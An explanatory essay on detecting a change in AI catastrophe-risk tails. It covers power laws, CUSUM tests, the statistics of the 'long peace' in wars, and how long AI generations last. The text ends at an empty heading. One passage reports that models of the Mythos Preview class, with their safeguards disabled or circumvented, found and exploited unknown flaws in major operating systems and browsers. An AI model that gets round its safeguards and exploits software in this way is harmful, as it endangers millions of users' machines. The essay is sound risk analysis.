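# Can a Generation of AI End Before a Change in Its Catastrophe Risk Is Detected?

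## What does it mean for a regime to end before its risk is known?

Catastrophe risk is the chance that a technology, or any other harmful process, causes a very large harm. For old hazards such as floods, analysts estimate that chance from past events, which works fairly well because a river will behave next year much as it did last year. They have less evidence for AI because developers often replace their models, and a new generation can do things the previous one could not. The record of harms from any one generation may therefore stop growing while it is still too short to support an estimate.

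Suppose a new generation of AI makes very large harms more likely than they used to be, and its developers replace it within a year. By then, five events have each killed more than 100 people, the same number as in the year before under the old generation. Each event under the new generation had a much higher chance of growing into a disaster ten or a hundred times as large, but the five on record may look just like the five before them. There will be no sixth, because the systems that would have caused it are out of use.

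### Heavy tails

Many quantities have a typical size. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the heights of adult men as an example: the tallest on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest. The populations of American towns are different, with the largest at least 150,000 times the smallest. Newman lists earthquakes and wars among the things that seem to behave like towns. In such cases a simple formula often describes the large events:

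P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

X is the size of an event, x_min is the threshold above which the formula holds, and P(X > x) is the chance that an event above the threshold also exceeds a larger size x. The tail exponent, α, sets how fast that chance falls as x grows. A lower α means a heavier tail, with more very large events.

If the threshold is 100 deaths and α falls from 1.5 under the old generation of AI to 1.0 under the new one, the chance that an event exceeds 1,000 deaths rises from 3% to 10%. The relative increase is larger at higher death tolls. The chance of exceeding 10,000 deaths rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the chance of exceeding 100,000 rises from 0.003% to 0.1%, a factor of about thirty. The average event kills 300 people when α is 1.5. When α is 1.0, the formula has no finite average, but cutting the distribution off at the world's population gives an average of about 1,800.

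The new generation is roughly six times as deadly per event, but almost none of that difference shows in five events. The chance that none of the five kills more than 1,000 people is 85% with the old tail and 59% with the new one, so a record with no such event is the most likely outcome either way. If one of the five did kill more than 1,000 people, alarm would be reasonable, but the event would be weak evidence that the tail had changed, because the chance of at least one such event was already 15% under the old tail.

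Estimating α directly is also too imprecise to help when there are only a few events. The usual estimate is one divided by the average logarithm of the events' sizes, with each size measured in multiples of the threshold. By Newman's formula, its standard error is about α divided by the square root of the number of events. With five events, an estimate of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.67, so a true value of 1.0 would be less than one standard error away.

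(Many papers, including Newman's and the studies of war below, quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by exactly one. All exponents here follow the formula above, so a published 2.5 appears as 1.5. Newman puts most power laws found in nature between 1 and 2 on this scale, which makes the two values in the example fairly ordinary.)

Whether harms from AI follow this formula is an open question. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurers might cover AI agents, argues that losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling the extremes. A change in the event rate alters how many events pass the threshold in a year, while a change in the tail alters how large those events are. According to the same analysis, incidents per unit of AI use appear to be falling while the worst loss that a single incident can cause appears to be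 rising, so someone who tracked only the incident rate would see an improvement and miss the rise in potential losses.

### Regimes and detection time

A regime is a period in which the process that produces harms stays roughly the same, so the event rate and the tail exponent do too. Its lifetime runs from its start until another regime replaces it. Successive models could belong to the same regime if they have the same abilities, safeguards and uses. A new regime could also begin without a new model, if people started using an existing one for something far more dangerous.

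Detection time runs from a change in the tail until a stated test, with a stated rate of false alarms, signals the change. The definition must include the false alarm rate because a test that sounded the alarm every day would detect every change immediately. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the trade-off with a small simulation. A stream of random numbers has an average of zero until the 500th observation, when the average rises to 0.1, a shift too small to see by eye. A standard test keeps a running score of the evidence for a change and signals when the score passes a limit. With the limit at 2, the test detects the shift after 60 more observations. With the limit at 1, it would react sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

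As Xie and colleagues point out, those 60 observations take two months to collect if one arrives each day and one second if sixty arrive each second. The test depends on the observations, not on how much time passes. For large harms, the observations are disasters, and the analyst cannot control how fast they arrive.

A regime ends before its risk is known when its lifetime is shorter than its detection time. Most classical change-detection theory does not cover this case because it assumes that a change is permanent, so a late alarm is worse than an early one but still useful. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) use a stricter rule, under which an alarm counts only if it comes within a fixed number of observations after the change, and any later alarm is a miss. This rule is more natural for decisions about the current generation of AI, such as whether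 to restrict it, because an alarm that comes after the generation has left service is too late to inform them.

### Two centuries of wars

When events are rare and vary enormously in size, a change in their risk can take a long time to detect. The best-known worked example concerns wars between states. Few very large ones have occurred since 1945, and scholars have argued for decades over whether this "long peace" reflects a real change or a run of luck. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, tested the question statistically in 2018.

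Clauset (2019) retells that study in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. The data cover 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, with a new one starting every 1.91 years on average. Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by size, meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 large wars, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years, which looks like a big improvement.

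To check it, Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of large wars never changes. Each simulation keeps the historical starting dates and draws each war's size at random from the whole historical list. In 62% of the simulated histories, there is a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. A period like the long peace is therefore more likely than not to occur somewhere in two centuries, even if the underlying process stays the same.

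Clauset then ran the simulation forward, continuing the postwar pattern of one large war every 12.8 years, to find when the pattern would fall below 95% of the simulated histories. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes the 2018 paper as finding that the pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner.

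Heavy tails are a large part of the reason. The fitted exponent for wars is 0.53, lower than either value in the AI example. Clauset illustrates such distributions with height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of them would pass long runs of tiny people and might well conclude that no giants were left.

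*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports a similar result from a different dataset, with an average wait of 136 years between conflicts that cause at least 10 million casualties. If such conflicts arrive at random at a constant rate, a 70-year period has about a 60% chance of containing none.

The figure of 100 to 140 years comes from one test, though, and depends on how that test was set up. Clauset took no change as the default and required the conventional 95% confidence to reject it. The test assumed that the postwar pattern would continue at exactly its past pace, and it used only the dates and sizes of wars. It counted large wars, which can become rarer because fewer wars begin or because fewer of them grow, so it did not test the tail exponent alone. Clauset grants that the small number of large wars weakens any test of this kind and partly explains the long wait. The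 result is consistent with a real change after 1945, provided the change was not dramatic.

Other statisticians have found some evidence of a change in the same wars. Nils Lid Hjort of the University of Oslo analysed the tail, using the 51 wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, and found the sharpest break in 1965. The exponent is 0.45 before that date and 0.93 after it, which means a much lighter tail, with a p-value of 0.007. That p-value overstates the evidence because it treats 1965 as a date fixed in advance, when Hjort found it by searching the same data. Hjort also ran a general test for any departure from constancy, which did not reject the hypothesis of no change, and a version tuned to detect a break of this kind, which gave a p-value of 0.06. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) later modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the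 largest and moved the most likely date to 1950.

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a method that assumes no particular distribution and found changes around 1910 and 1950, along with others in the 1830s and in 1994. They had first tested the available methods on simulated data, with 300 events drawn using an exponent of 1.05 followed by 300 using an exponent of 1.55. This is nearly the AI example in reverse, with sixty times as many events on each side. Most combinations of methods failed to detect exactly one change, and many reported several. Fagan and colleagues did find tools that performed better, so the test doesn't show that the task is hopeless, but an analyst using a standard package should expect trouble even with hundreds of events.

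Clauset told Nautilus that a model which included where wars were fought, who fought them and why might shorten the wait "to some degree". Tracking changes within each war also provides more data. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) followed battle deaths year by year and obtained 1,415 yearly changes in intensity from 188 civil wars. For wars between states they had only 97 such changes from 18 wars, too few to describe on their own. They were studying how wars grow and did not test for a trend. In passing, they describe claims of a lasting decline as still controversial.

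So the wait can be shortened somewhat. But even Hjort's reading of the evidence, the most favourable to a break, rested on 14 wars over the 38 years after the supposed break, and specialists with two centuries of records have not settled the matter. Meanwhile, the peace may be coming to an end. According to *UCDP* (2026), an announcement from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, there were eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since the programme's records began in 1946. That count includes conflicts far too small for Clauset's category of large wars, so it doesn't refute anything. But it raises the possibility that the years after 1945 were a separate, safer regime that will end before anyone has the data to confirm it existed.

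### The comparison

Researchers have had two hundred years of wars to study, but they may have only months to study a generation of AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, the research group behind a composite index of model performance, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The median lead since then has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures are only a hint about how long a regime lasts, because a model can stay in use long after it loses first place.

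What matters is how the lifetime compares with the wait for evidence:

regime lifetime against (events needed) ÷ (events per year)

If the left side is smaller, the regime will usually end first. Clauset's result fits this form. At one large war every 12.8 years, another 100 to 140 years would add 8 to 11 large wars to the five already counted, for a total of about 13 to 16. If a test for AI needed the same number of events, then at five large-harm events a year it would take around three years, but the generation in the opening example lasted only one year. The number for AI could be quite different, since it depends on how much the tail has changed and how many false alarms one will tolerate.

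The division gives an average detection time, but events come irregularly. A process that averages five events a year will produce between two and eight in most years, so some regimes will produce enough evidence early and others late. The formula also implies that better safeguards can delay detection. If they halve the number of large-harm events a year without changing how large those events can become, fewer people die, but a change in the tail takes twice as long to detect.

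## How many large-harm events does it take to detect a change in the tail?

The rough figure from the long peace, 13 to 16 large events, came from one test on one dataset. Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving one observation at a time, gives a more general answer. Its standard formula gives about 49 events for detecting a fall in the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.0. An analyst who tolerates many false alarms could detect it with about 16. Both figures assume that the analyst knows the old exponent exactly, and nobody knows it exactly for AI.

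### Scoring each event

Suppose an analyst believes that the exponent used to be 1.5 and fears that it has fallen to 1.0. Each new event fits one of these values better than the other. The log-likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the logarithm of the event's probability density under the new tail divided by its density under the old one. For events that follow the power law, it comes to

score = ln(α₁/α₀) + (α₀ − α₁) × ln(x / x_min)

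where α₀ is the old exponent, α₁ is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. With 1.5 and 1.0, the score is −0.41 plus half the logarithm of the event's size in multiples of the threshold. If the threshold is 100 deaths, an event that barely passes it scores −0.41, which favours the old tail. An event with 225 deaths scores zero. One with 1,000 deaths scores 0.75, and every further tenfold increase in size adds 1.15.

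The running-score test in the simulation by Xie and colleagues is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds these scores up until the total reaches the limit, starting from zero and going back to zero whenever the total would turn negative. Five events might go like this:

| Deaths | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
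| 160 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| 110 | −0.36 | 0.85 |

Scores average −0.07 per event while the old tail lasts, so without the restart at zero, the total would sink to about −36 after 500 events. Once the tail had changed, scores would average 0.095, and the total would need almost 400 events to climb back to zero. Xie and colleagues explain that the restart is equivalent to measuring how far the plain sum has risen above its lowest point so far. The time of that lowest point is also the best estimate of when the change happened.

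### From the limit to a number of events

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how the choice of limit trades false alarms against delay, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to Lorden's work, sets out the argument. While nothing has changed, a run of scores that starts at any given event has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever climbing to ln(γ). A CUSUM test with its limit at ln(γ) therefore goes at least γ events, on average, between false alarms. After a real change, the total climbs by an average of D per event, so

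events needed ≈ ln(γ) / D

D is the information per event. Lorden proved that when γ is very large, no test with the same control over false alarms can have an appreciably shorter worst-case delay.

For a power law, D takes one step to derive. The logarithm of an event's size, in multiples of the threshold, averages 1/α. After the change that average is 1/α₁, and putting it into the score gives

D = ln(α₁/α₀) + (α₀ − α₁)/α₁ = ln(α₁/α₀) + α₀/α₁ − 1

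If γ = 100, ln(γ) is 4.61. For a fall from 1.5 to 1.0, D is −0.405 + 1.5 − 1, or about 0.095, and the formula gives about 49 events. For a fall from 1.5 to 0.75, D is about 0.307 and the formula gives about 15 events. At five events a year, 49 events would take roughly ten years and 15 would take roughly three.

The number of events needed depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, so a fall from 3 to 2 also takes about 49 events to detect. Smaller changes take many more. A fall from 1.5 to 1.25 has a D of only 0.018 and needs about 260 events, more than five times as many as a fall from 1.5 to 1.

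### Why improvement takes longer to detect

An improvement from 1.0 to 1.5 reverses the first example, but D is now 0.072 and the count rises to about 64. Each event's score is the same as before with the sign switched, so an event can add at most 0.41 in favour of a lighter tail, and only if it barely passes the threshold. Reaching the limit would therefore take at least 12 events, even if all of them were the smallest possible.

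Evidence of a heavier tail has no such ceiling. A single event with 2.25 million deaths would take the total from zero to the limit, whereas detecting a lighter tail requires waiting until the absence of enormous events becomes surprising. If a developer introduced safeguards that made the tail lighter, it would therefore take longer to confirm this from the harm record than to detect an equally large change for the worse.

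### How rough is the formula?

Lorden's result is exact only in the limit of very large γ, and γ is only 100 here. An exact calculation is possible because the sizes follow a power law, so their logarithms follow an exponential distribution. In the first example, a limit of 4.61 gives a false alarm about once every 2,300 events, instead of the once every 100 that the analyst asked for, and detection takes 45 events on average. Lowering the limit to 1.81 brings false alarms to one per 100 events and cuts the average wait for detection to 16 events.

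| Change in α | D | Formula, γ = 100 | Exact average, one false alarm per 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.0 | 0.095 | 49 | 16 |
| 1.5 to 0.75 | 0.307 | 15 | 8 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.072 | 64 | 22 |

Whether the answer is 49 or 16 events depends on how reliable the alarm needs to be. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so an average wait can be converted into a probability. With an average of one false alarm per 100 events, the chance of a false alarm within the first 16 events is about 15%. Few governments would restrict a technology on that basis alone. With the stricter limit, the chance of a false alarm within 45 events is about 2%. The formula's 49 is therefore a reasonable figure for an alarm that people could act on, and 16 is closer to the number needed for an early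 hint.

Detection takes somewhat fewer events if the analyst knows when the change happened, for instance because it came with the release of a new model. The test can then start on that date and never restart. If the analyst accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, detecting a fall from 1.5 to 1.0 takes 33 events on average.

The Shewhart chart, an older and much cruder tool from factory quality control, tests each event separately and ignores earlier ones. If it sounds the alarm at any event with more than about 2,150 deaths, it gives one false alarm per 100 events, like CUSUM, and detects the fall to 1.0 after about 22 events. That is not much later than CUSUM's 16, because the largest events provide so much of the evidence in a heavy tail. Under the stricter standard of one false alarm per 2,300 events, the Shewhart chart needs about 174 events against CUSUM's 45, because adding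 up the evidence from ordinary events helps more when false alarms must be rare.

### What the analyst does not know

All these counts assume that the analyst knows the old exponent, the new exponent and the threshold, and that the events are independent. In practice, analysts have to estimate or guess most of this, and their errors can make a large difference.

Uncertainty about the old exponent is the biggest problem. An estimate from 25 earlier events has a standard error of 20%, so a true value of 1.5 could easily be estimated as 1.8 or 1.2. Suppose the analyst bases the test on this estimate, again looking for a fall of a third, with the limit at 4.61. If the estimate is 1.8, ordinary events look too large, and false alarms occur about every 180 events instead of every 2,300. If the estimate is 1.2, detecting a real fall to 1.0 takes about 180 events instead of 45. Errors at least this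 large, in either direction, would happen about a third of the time.

Quality-control engineers also face this problem. *Exponential CUSUM Charts with Estimated Control Limits* examines a CUSUM test on exponential data, which is also what the logarithms of power-law sizes produce, but the test looks for a falling average instead of a rising one. Estimation error made false alarms harder to control and slowed detection, and the baseline sample had to be "quite large" before the test performed nearly as well as it would with a known average. For a control chart of single measurements, *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) reports a recommendation of at least 300 baseline observations. Some production lines can supply that many in an afternoon, but collecting them would take 60 years at five large-harm events a year.

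According to the same review, the average time between false alarms is not enough to judge a test, because estimated limits can raise that average while also making early false alarms more likely. This can happen because a few unlucky baselines produce limits so loose that the test almost never signals, and those very long waits pull up the average.

Not knowing the new exponent adds fewer events to the count. According to Xie and colleagues, analysts usually either score the events with whichever new exponent fits them best or average over a range of possible values. The first method needs a higher limit because some exponent will fit almost any short run of events rather well, which makes a high score by chance more likely. *Beyond boundaries* gives Lorden's error formula for tests of this kind, which implies an increase of about half the logarithm of the limit, apart from a constant. That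 would raise the limit from 4.61 to about 5.5 and the count from 49 events to about 58.

The date of the change is usually unknown as well, and no single test is best for every date. Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, give extra weight to the first observations after monitoring begins. Their test detects early changes quickly but is slower to detect late ones. They therefore run several weightings at once and signal a change when any of them detects one. For AI, that would cover both a model that is more dangerous from the day of its release and one that becomes more dangerous months later, when people find a new use for it. But their method, like most others, first requires a training period in which nothing changes.

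The formula also treats each event as independent evidence, but a single flaw in a widely used model might cause several disasters in the same month, and five events with one cause provide much less evidence than five unrelated ones. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for such data, which scores each event by how surprising it is given the earlier ones. The number of events needed then depends on how much information each event adds to the earlier ones, which can be far less than D.

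### Tests for a changed tail exponent

Statisticians have built tests for this kind of change, mostly for financial markets. *Change-point tests for the tail parameter* (2020) traces the theory back to a 2001 paper by Quintos and colleagues, who applied their tests to the Asian financial crisis. Those tests used Hill's estimator, the same estimate of α that Newman gives.

The performance of such a test depends heavily on where the analyst sets the start of the tail. Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, simulated series of 1,000 observations in which the exponent of the underlying noise fell from 3 to 1. This change is so large that, by Lorden's formula, detecting it would take only about five events. Their test uses a complete series and checks whether the largest observations are spread evenly across it. When the change came at the halfway point,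 the test detected it 99% of the time using the 20 largest observations.

The test did much worse when the change came a quarter of the way through the series. It detected the change in only 6% of series using the 10 largest observations, 71% using the 50 largest and 85% using the 70 largest. Nearly all the largest observations came after the change, when the tail was heavy, but most of them would have fallen in that part of the series anyway. Even without a change, only two or three of the 10 largest would be expected in the first quarter, so finding none there is weak evidence. A change is therefore harder to detect when the record before it is short, even if the change is enormous and the record after it is long.

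Kim and Lee found no rule for choosing the best number of observations, so they recommend using 50 to 100 out of 1,000 or 100 to 200 out of 3,000. They also correct for clustering by measuring how often one extreme observation directly follows another. If half of the extremes come just before another extreme, the correction shrinks the test statistic by a factor of about 1.4. Their preferred test uses the timing of the large observations, not their size, so it would also respond if large events simply became more frequent.

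Testing a finished series once is easier than monitoring data as they arrive. An analyst who reruns an ordinary 5% test after every new event is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Hoga and Wied (2015) knew of no earlier method for monitoring the tail exponent in real time, so they developed one in *Sequential monitoring of the tail behavior of dependent data*. They tested it on simulated series in which the exponent halved from 4 to 2. The formula gives 15 events for a fall of the same proportion, from 1.5 to 0.75.

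The test performed far worse than the formula suggests. In series of 2,000 observations, with the first quarter used for training and a 5% false-alarm level, it detected 41% of changes that came early in the monitoring and 28% of those that came halfway through. After a halfway change, 750 observations remained. Hoga and Wied count the largest fifth of observations as the tail, so about 150 of those 750 belonged to it. That is ten times the formula's 15, yet the test still missed most of the changes. In series of 500 observations, it detected 27% of early changes and 19% of halfway changes, but it also raised a false alarm in about 11% of comparable series with no change.

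Some of this is specific to their setup. The simulated data imitate financial returns, which alternate between calm and turbulent periods, so neighbouring observations contain much of the same information. The test compares the training period with a moving window that, in the longer series, holds only 20 tail observations at a time. An estimate from 20 observations has a standard error of about 22%, and the test ignores observations that have left the window. A CUSUM test that used all the observations should do better, but its user needs to know what kind of change to look for. Hoga and Wied designed their test for people who don't know this.

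Their work also shows how hard it can be to detect an improvement. They first considered a simpler test, which compares the training period with everything observed since. If the tail becomes lighter some time after monitoring begins, the earlier observations from the heavier tail still dominate the estimate. In very long series, this test is no more likely to signal a change when the tail has become lighter than when it hasn't changed. They introduced the moving window to solve this problem.

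A general increase in the size of events can also trigger a false signal that the tail has changed. When Hoga and Wied made their simulated data more volatile but left the exponent alone, the test still signalled a changed exponent in 13% to 17% of series. They also applied it to the daily losses of Bank of America's shares from 2007 to 2012, which include the financial crisis. Tests for the size of unusually bad days signalled a change in November 2007, August 2008 and early 2009, with the most extreme losses detected last. The test of the exponent correctly gave no signal, since losses had become larger overall but the ratio of extreme losses to large ones had stayed about the same.

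Harms from AI could change in the same way. If every event became twice as deadly and the exponent stayed at 1.5, about 2.8 times as many events would pass a fixed threshold, but the sizes of those above it would follow the same power law as before. CUSUM on sizes would correctly find no change, so an analyst would also have to monitor the event rate to detect the increased danger. Conversely, *Change Point Tests for the Tail Index of β-Mixing Random Variables* (Hoga, 2016) notes that the exponent carries information that standard measures of volatility do not capture.

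### Newer methods for heavy-tailed data

Researchers have recently been developing real-time detection methods that assume less about the data. Most detect changes in an average, and they usually need a finite variance, which a power law lacks when α is 2 or less. Taking logarithms of the event sizes solves this problem because the logarithms have a finite variance. Their average is 1/α, so a fall in α from 1.5 to 1.0 raises it from 0.67 to 1.0.

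*Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2023) offers a method that limits how far any one observation can move the running estimate. The method guarantees a maximum false-positive rate for a finite amount of data without assuming any particular distribution, but it needs a lot of data. If the standard deviation is at most 1 and the analyst knows the average to within a range of 1, which suits the logarithms in the example, the error bound in the proof is not useful until more than 7,000 observations have arrived. The paper acknowledges that the constants in the proof are not the best possible and suggests others that work well in experiments. Even so, the method was designed for streams such as cloud-computing data, where thousands of observations are common.

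A test can also limit the influence of extreme values by ranking observations instead of averaging them. *Asymptotic delay times of sequential tests based on U-statistics* (2020) finds that such a test detects a change sooner than a comparison of averages does when the data have heavier tails. This helps when extreme values are mostly noise, but it may not help detect a change in the tail itself, because extreme values are then a large part of the evidence.

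Some changes are too small for any test to detect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study data in which some fraction of the entries can be arbitrarily wrong, as death tolls and causes in a record of disasters might be. If a change is below a certain size, which depends on that fraction, waiting longer does not help, because the bad entries could produce the same pattern. A shift in the average is also undetectable if it is much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of observations before the change. With ten events under the old tail, 1/√n is 0.32, about the same as the 0.33 shift in the average logarithm when α falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The paper leaves out the constants, so this limit is only an order of magnitude.

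A change is harder to detect for AI than in any of these examples, because AI has no settled earlier exponent to compare new events with. The analyst would have to estimate the exponents of both generations and compare them. That comparison needs about 95 large-harm events from each generation to have an 80% chance of telling an exponent of 1.5 from 1.0 at the usual 5% significance level.

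## How long does one generation of AI capabilities last?

A generation of AI capabilities lasts from about seven weeks to several years, depending on what counts as its end. The easiest end point to identify is the date a new model reaches the top of a leaderboard. But many new models leave the process that produces harms largely unchanged, so they do not start a new regime.

### Time at the top

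The leaderboard behind the seven-week figure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score, which lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is relative, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Based on Epoch's release dates and scores as of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. The lead then changed 17 times. Sixteen models took it and lost it after 16 to 104 days, with a median of 48 days, close to the seven weeks that The Decoder reported. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026 and still held it 84 days later, the longest stay since early 2025, so leads have not steadily become shorter.

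Many of these changes were small. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although the 90% confidence interval for its score is 3.6 points wide. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI overtook its own model. Only two gains were larger than four points, and both came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, in September and December 2024.

The seven-week figure is therefore a better measure of how closely companies compete than of risk. An insurer who started a new loss record with each new leader would needlessly discard most of the usable data.

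### Doubling times

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt each task six times. It fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. This figure describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

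According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time since 2024 closer to three months.

Smooth growth has no natural breaks, so the length of a generation depends on both the doubling time and how much growth we choose to count as a new generation. At one doubling every four months, a generation lasts four months if a doubling is enough and about 13 months if it takes a tenfold increase. Starting from GPT-5, a tenfold increase would be from an afternoon's work to about three working days.

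The measure is also nearing its upper limit. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its results, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

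### A change of method

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are the best-documented break in AI progress since GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability), two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

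The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may be smaller in other fields. Using newer data, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before them.

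If reasoning models mark a new generation, the one that began with GPT-4 in March 2023 lasted 18 months, and its successor has lasted 27 months so far. But the date of the break is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. Some smoothly accelerating curves also fit the individual measures well, so there may have been no sharp break. New scores for AI models arrive every few weeks, and if analysts cannot agree on a date with that much data, a change in the harm record will be much harder to date.

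### Progress at Anthropic

There may have been another break since. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models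 may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would explain the drop to 1.4. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

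If a generation means a fixed gain in ability, though, faster progress shortens it. A gain that used to take a year takes six months at twice the pace, and between eight and nine months at 1.4 times the pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing some of the research, and according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An estimate based on the past few years could therefore overstate how long the next generation will last.

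### Which changes would alter the tail?

The tail exponent depends on how far a harmful event can grow before something stops it. A model that answers questions slightly better than its predecessor has little effect on how far such an event can grow. A model that can work alone for days might have a larger effect, because it can take many more harmful steps before a person notices. A model that finds flaws in widely used software might too, because a single flaw can expose millions of machines.

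A leaderboard can miss such a change, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, models of its class, with their safeguards disabled or circumvented, have found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders had time to patch their software. Epoch's data does not include the model. The only change in ECI leadership that April was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced its GPT-5.4 Pro.

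Anthropic's version of the index did show a jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from the company's graph that the index rose about 8 points in the two months before Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. METR's time horizon is more relevant because it measures how much an agent can do alone, but Mythos Preview arrived just as that measure was reaching its limit.

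A new ability of this kind is probably the most useful marker for catastrophe risk. If GPT-4, the first reasoning models and Mythos Preview each began a new regime, the first two regimes lasted 18 and 19 months. A year and a half is a reasonable working figure, but it is based on only two intervals between dates picked in hindsight, like Hjort's break in the war data. A new ability also causes no harm while its developer prevents anyone from using it. The case for much longer regimes starts from the fact that harm requires use.

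### The case for a slower clock

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but expect its effects on society to arrive at the speed of human and organisational change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which are transformative but still "normal" technologies.

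Kapoor and colleagues write about society in general, but their argument also applies to harm. An AI system that can run a hospital's drug orders cannot poison anyone until a hospital lets it place them. The chance of extreme harm depends on which systems are in use and what powers people have given them, so the current best model may be irrelevant. A company that has built and tested a process around an old model has good reason to keep using it.

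*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors, and only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Benchmarks also don't fully measure what organisations need. According to Kapoor and colleagues, AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the leading agents' papers. If real work is more like that research than like METR's tasks, the time horizon overstates how fast the deployed systems are changing.

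Open-weight models strengthen the argument. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. By another measure the lag could be longer, since Epoch compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag is roughly how long an ability stays only with companies that can withdraw it. After that, the ability is permanently available, and retiring the closed model that introduced it no longer ends the danger.

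Together, these points suggest that a generation lasts as long as the habits and software of large organisations, which could easily be five or ten years. The record of harms would then have far more time to grow than any leaderboard implies.

### What the adoption figures show

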